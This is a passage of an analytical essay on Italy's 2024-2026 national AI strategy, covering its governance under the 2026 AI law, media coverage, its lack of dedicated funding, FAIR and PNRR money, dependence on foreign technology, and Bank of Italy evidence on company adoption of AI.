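Neither the AI law nor the prime-ministerial decree of 6 May 2026 on updating the strategy creates the foundation that was to run the strategy's fund and monitor its actions. The strategy still has no separate fund. The law gives coordination and monitoring to the digital department of the prime minister's office. The government could set up a foundation by other means, but it has already given that department much of the foundation's intended work.

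This has not made monitoring much less independent than the committee planned, since the committee suggested putting the foundation under the prime minister's direct control. The main loss is capacity, because the department has many other responsibilities.

The Chamber also amended the bill to give the government a coordination committee to guide the public bodies and foundations active in AI. The committee covers research, development and adoption, so it takes over part of the proposed foundation's coordinating role. Nicita and other Democrats tried to add the ministers of labour, culture, education and defence to it, but the Senate rejected the proposal in September.

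The May 2026 decree by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri set up a different body, Greco's new committee for updating the strategy. According to the decree, its thirteen members include officials or experts chosen by the enterprise, university and defence ministries and by the prime minister's office. Benanti, Camisani Calzolari and Raffiotta return from the first committee, and Andrea Orlandini takes part as president of AIxIA. Ministries thus have a more formal role than in 2023, when almost all the members came from universities and research bodies.

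The new committee may hold hearings with companies, researchers, local authorities and unions. Representatives of AgID and the cybersecurity agency sit on its technical secretariat, and committee members must keep their discussions secret. The committee has no budget of its own, so Greco can propose the foundation again but, as in 2024, depends on the government to create and finance it.

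## What researchers, companies and newspapers said, and how Greco answered

Outside Parliament, the warmest praise for the strategy came from the people who had written or commissioned it. Its critics were mostly academics and economists, many of whom were judging Italian AI policy as a whole rather than the document. Greco is not known to have replied publicly to any named critic. He has defended the strategy and the government's plans in general terms, although some of his statements are relevant to particular objections.

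### How newspapers covered the text

AgID released the full text on 22 July 2024. Its announcement, *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), included three supportive statements, none of which mentioned money. Greco said that the strategy treats AI as "un concreto motore di sviluppo" (a concrete engine of development) for Italy, uses the country's particular strengths and promotes transparent, reliable systems in line with its values. Butti said the text was already helping the government to write laws and policies. Mario Nobile, AgID's director general, thought that Italy's research and competitive companies made the country a good place for AI to develop.

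The trade site LineaEDP's article *La Strategia Italiana per l'AI 2024-2026 è disponibile online* repeated the press release almost word for word. In *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence*, the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore explained the facilitators, the foundation and the proposed fund for companies, and reported the weaknesses the committee had found in Italian business and education. But it quoted only the committee and the officials behind the strategy, and gave no amount for the fund.

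The newspaper also repeated an implausible forecast that generative AI could raise Italian GDP by up to 18.2% a year. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ten Bank of Italy economists writing in their own names, estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years.

In *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) examined 563 print articles about AI published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Corriere della Sera, La Repubblica and Il Giornale between 1 May and 15 August 2024. They recorded each article's angle, the companies and institutions it mentioned and the words it used for AI. All four newspapers wrote mainly from the viewpoint of people who run companies. The papers illustrated benefits with real products but usually treated risks as hypothetical,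 and three-quarters of the articles did not mention AI's effects on work.

Carrer and Chiusi did not measure coverage of the strategy itself. Their Corriere sample spans only two months, so it probably ends before the strategy's full text came out. The Hermes Center, which published the study, is a digital rights group that had campaigned for an independent AI authority in Italy.

In November 2023, before the strategy came out, AIxIA asked for binding rules on generative models in an open letter, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*.

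### A plan without a budget

The most common objection is the lack of money, and earlier Italian strategies had the same problem. In *Politiche dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), D'Albergo and Giovanelli, political sociologists at Sapienza University in Rome, trace three national strategies under three governments. Neither of them sat on Greco's committee.

The first strategy, from 2020, aimed for €2.5 billion in AI investment over five years. It relied on a €45 million technology fund, which the government suspended in 2022, and on a general innovation fund that was not reserved for AI. The second, the 2021 programme that Greco's committee replaced, had 24 measures, as the 2024 strategy does, but it named possible funding for 16 of them. For 14 of those, the money was to come at least partly from the PNRR.

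By that standard the 2024 strategy, which names none, was a step backwards. The 2021 programme was easier to draw up, though, because PNRR money had just become available, whereas by 2024 it was running out.

D'Albergo and Giovanelli describe CDP Venture Capital's AI Fund as the strategy's "leva di investimento" (investment lever), which has to make up for the decline in PNRR money. This fairly describes how the government has behaved, but the committee never counted the fund's billion towards its plan.

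Greco endorsed the billion a few months later, in slides for a talk in October 2024. He presented it as one of two pillars of the government's AI bill, the other being training and the return of researchers from abroad. He called it "essenziale" for closing an enormous gap between the visibility of Italian research and its small effect on business. This is his clearest public statement on money, but he was defending the bill in general. His defence addresses the objection only for start-ups and other companies that can sell shares.

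Greco was right about the gap. Bellomarini and colleagues report that in 2022 Italy produced just over half as many highly cited AI papers as Germany, but only about a twentieth as many AI patent applications. They also think that Italy's venture capital and technology-transfer programmes are still small, which suggests that the billion euros is aimed at a real problem but may not be enough to solve it.

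### Luca Manuelli's defence proposal

Luca Manuelli, who was not on the committee, teaches AI at Unimarconi, a university in Rome, and is president of the trade publication Industria Italiana. *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA. Ma non non basta* (Manuelli, 2025) mostly discusses the AI bill, which he considered a significant step forward. But he warned that the financial-neutrality clause could prevent training, digital infrastructure and help for small companies from being delivered. He also wrote that Italy had not yet put its updated national plan into operation with adequate money and management, a criticism that applies to the strategy too.

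Manuelli calculated that the €1 billion would provide less than €70 million a year for AI. He seems to have assumed, without a published allocation, that €200 million a year would be split equally between AI, robotics and quantum technology. Even so, his estimate was high compared with what the AI Fund had called in by the end of 2025.

Manuelli's solution was to use part of Italy's planned increase in defence and security spending. Italy had promised NATO to raise spending that is not strictly military by 1.5% of GDP over ten years, which he put at €32.25 billion. He estimated that 20% to 30% of the annual increase would provide €325 million to €500 million a year for AI with civilian and military uses. The calculation is questionable because €32.25 billion is about 1.5% of one year's GDP. If the commitment refers to annual spending, much more money would eventually be available.

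Even his lower estimate exceeds CDP Venture Capital's planned annual investment, and the government could spend the money on grants and public projects as well as shares. But the money would have to go to fields such as cybersecurity, infrastructure maintenance, emergency logistics and drones, and most of the strategy's actions for schools and universities would still have no funding. Manuelli himself thought the plan raised serious ethical questions, and he asked for democratic control and independent supervision.

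He also wanted the prime minister to invite state-controlled companies, including Enel, Leonardo and Poste Italiane, to set up AI laboratories, with their AI spending exempt from tax for five years. The exemption would reduce state revenue, so it would not avoid the budget problem. The projects he recommended included AI4SAFETY, a workplace safety platform promoted by the university observatory he directs.

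### FAIR and the end of PNRR money

FAIR received €114.5 million from the PNRR, and 40% of its budget was for southern Italy, according to Greco's slides. Its members include the National Research Council, twelve public universities and five large companies. Greco's own university, the University of Calabria, is a member, so he knew the partnership well but also had an institutional interest in its survival.

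The money produced results. D'Albergo and Giovanelli credit FAIR's members with a central role in projects such as Minerva, one of the first Italian large language models. They also cite figures from the Polytechnic University of Milan showing that new doctoral scholarships in AI rose from 156 in 2022 to 342 in 2023. The 2021 programme also created new research posts, but its measures to attract talent did not work.

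FAIR was still active when Fondazione Leonardo, a foundation linked to the aerospace and defence company Leonardo, prepared a report on Italian AI. In *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA*, Floridi and Lovecchio (2026) thank FAIR for its data and list it among Italy's distinctive public initiatives. It is unclear what money will replace the €114.5 million. It is also unclear how many of the researchers hired with PNRR funds have found permanent posts, so the committee's warning that they would leave is neither confirmed nor refuted.

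Greco's slides list three successive intakes to the national doctorate in AI, of 157, 159 and 203. If these figures count scholarships, the third intake already exceeded the strategy's overall target of at least 200 a year. Three of the five linked programmes were still below the separate target of 40 each. The programme led by Rome's Campus Bio-Medico University had 39, Naples had 35 and Turin had 30. The committee was therefore mainly asking the government to maintain the existing level of training and spread it more evenly, so the targets were less ambitious than they look on their own.

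### Dependence on foreign models and hardware

The committee saw reliance on foreign AI as one of the main dangers for Italy, and its members continued to argue this publicly. Giuliano Noci, a committee member and vice-rector of Milan's Polytechnic University, told Adnkronos in 2024 that the debate focused too much on privacy and regulation. He feared that Italy would lack the data to train its own systems and would have to adopt models shaped by other cultures. In his October slides, Greco praised the AI bill for trying to make Italy an innovator and not only a user of technology developed mostly across the Atlantic.

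D'Albergo and Giovanelli are sceptical about how much independence is possible. They interpret Meloni's phrase about an "Italian way" to AI as part of a wider effort to win back national control from the EU. Unlike earlier Italian strategies, the 2024–2026 strategy includes a list of risks. D'Albergo and Giovanelli think this list serves that effort because it defines the dangers of AI as dangers to Italy in particular.

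They point out that three early Italian language models depended on European resources. Minerva, iGenius's Italia and a model by the company Istella all used Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU and the Italian research ministry jointly funded. This is a stronger objection to Meloni's slogan than to the strategy, since the committee wanted Italian research to become competitive within Europe.

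Their second point is more damaging to the government, which has sought independence partly through alliances with large American companies, including CDP Venture Capital's agreement with OpenAI. According to d'Albergo and Giovanelli, the agreement lets OpenAI invest in Italian start-ups through the fund and run training in Italian universities. That may bring money and expertise, but it could deepen the dependence the committee warned about. The committee did not negotiate the agreement, so this criticism applies to the government and the fund.

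Floridi and Lovecchio are more optimistic about Italian models. They list six, including Minerva and Fastweb's MIIA, and count two supercomputers in Italy among the five most powerful in Europe. But they put dependence on foreign technology, mainly hardware, first among the country's weaknesses, and rate its probability as high and its impact as critical. Colosseum, a supercomputer announced by the Italian company Domyn, will use thousands of chips from the American company Nvidia, according to a caption in Manuelli's article. Italian language models like those proposed in the strategy could reduce dependence on foreign software and cultural assumptions, but they would still need imported chips.

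### Scattered programmes and changes of government

Critics who think Italy is attempting too much at once are usually referring to its many support programmes rather than the strategy's 24 actions. Bellomarini and colleagues note that the strategy relies on existing innovation hubs and "competence centres", which help companies adopt new technology. They see the network's wide regional coverage as a strength. But its funding is small and unstable, and its work is split between many initiatives with no shared plan.

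The competence centres received €186 million from 2019 to 2025, or about €27 million a year. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research for industry, receive €2.2 billion a year in public money. Fraunhofer is much larger and does a wider range of work, so the two are not direct equivalents, but the difference is still large.

Floridi and Lovecchio also criticise the scattering of resources, which they say stops projects from reaching a useful size. They ask for an additional €800 million to €1.2 billion over 2026–2028:

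- about €500 million for an AI venture capital fund;
- €150 million for tax incentives to bring skilled people back to Italy;
- €100 million for university technology-transfer offices;
- the rest for training, data infrastructure and coordination.

The first item is the same size as CDP Venture Capital's existing AI Fund, which the report mentions elsewhere. If it is the same money, the new funding requested falls to between €300 million and €700 million.

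The report draws on official statistics, market research, company data and interviews, and Floridi and Lovecchio warn that many of the figures are not comparable. Leonardo helped review the report, as did Altilia, a company in which CDP Venture Capital has invested. Industry groups, including the employers' federation Confindustria and the start-up association Italian Tech Alliance, supplied data, but this does not mean they endorsed the report's conclusions or took a position on Greco's strategy. Unlike the strategy's published action sheets, the report attaches indicators and responsible bodies to its recommendations.

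Changes of government have made it harder to carry out any plan. According to d'Albergo and Giovanelli, the first strategy lost its political support when Giuseppe Conte's second government fell in 2021. Meloni's government then replaced every expert who had worked on the second strategy. They call this a predictable form of "spoil system", in which a new government appoints its own people. They acknowledge that the new committee was more varied, with members working in Switzerland and the United States.

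Greco's slides give three reasons for a new strategy: the rules had changed, people were more aware of AI's risks, and the technology had advanced. All three are sound, since ChatGPT and the final AI Act both came after the 2021 programme. They justify updating the plan but do not explain why none of the earlier experts stayed. In November 2025, when he took charge of the Italian rectors' digital strategy group, Greco called for a long-term vision and alliances between research, business and institutions, according to Prima Pagina News' *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale. I rettori italiani scelgono Gianluigi Greco* (2025). He was talking about universities and did not mention the national strategy.

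In *Strategie e narrazioni pubbliche per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), La Foresta, of the University of Naples Federico II, also blames discontinuity. She compared the vocabulary of strategies from Finland, the Netherlands, Italy, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, and used a statistical measure of shared words to see how closely each text resembled the AI Act. Italy's strategy came out in the middle, divided between ethical aims and the wish to compete.

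This is weak evidence about Greco's document. La Foresta lists the 2024 strategy among her sources, but she dates the Italian strategy to 2021 and connects it to the PNRR. She judges Italy's results by a 2023 ranking of government readiness for AI, which placed the country 32nd in the world before Greco's committee had published anything. Similar wording is also little evidence of whether a government carries out its plans.

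Bellomarini and colleagues offer better evidence on that question. In June 2026, almost two years after the strategy came out, they found that the regulatory sandboxes the committee had recommended were not yet fully under way and that practical work on data sharing was still taking shape. The government is responsible for both delays, which are failures of implementation, but the committee made them harder to detect by deciding not to publish deadlines.

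The AI law's choice of supervisors, which departed from the committee's advice, also met opposition outside Parliament. D'Albergo and Giovanelli report that civil society groups and Italy's data protection authority wanted an independent body, and that before the law passed, the European Commission asked the government to reconsider.

### Company adoption and the case against broad subsidies

The Bank of Italy surveys companies with at least 20 employees. Bellomarini and colleagues report that the share using AI doubled to 27% in 2025 and reached 32% in early 2026, but only 5% used it intensively. Floridi and Lovecchio give a lower overall figure of 16.4%, probably because their source includes smaller companies. They put the share at 53.1% for large companies and 15.7% for small and medium-sized ones. The strategy probably contributed little to the recent growth, because the foundation that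 was supposed to control the strategy's facilitators does not exist.

The economists also tested whether AI had made companies more productive. They followed about 900 companies from 2022 to 2026 and compared those that adopted AI in 2024, 2025 or 2026 with similar companies that had not yet adopted it. They found no systematic effect on revenue per worker, employment or investment. Among surveyed companies that used AI, 70% said it had not yet changed their labour productivity, although half expected an improvement within three years.

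The result weakens the case for simply paying as many companies as possible to buy AI, but it does not prove that AI is useless to Italian companies. The period was short, and companies often have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. Bellomarini and colleagues add that general subsidies tend to have shallow effects, and that powerful suppliers can absorb part of the money by raising prices. A discount on software also does not fix a lack of skills, the obstacle that companies mentioned most often.

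They recommend expert guidance, selective grants for pilot projects, support for specialised suppliers, clearer rules and shared data. Much of this is already in the strategy, so their paper supports the committee's general approach to companies, though it criticises the state of Italian programmes. Their main example is Singapore's "100 Experiments". A company proposes a specific problem, and a team of engineers and researchers usually spends about six months building a working prototype. The state pays a large part of the cost, and the company then decides whether to adopt the prototype. The committee's facilitators and project finance could work similarly.
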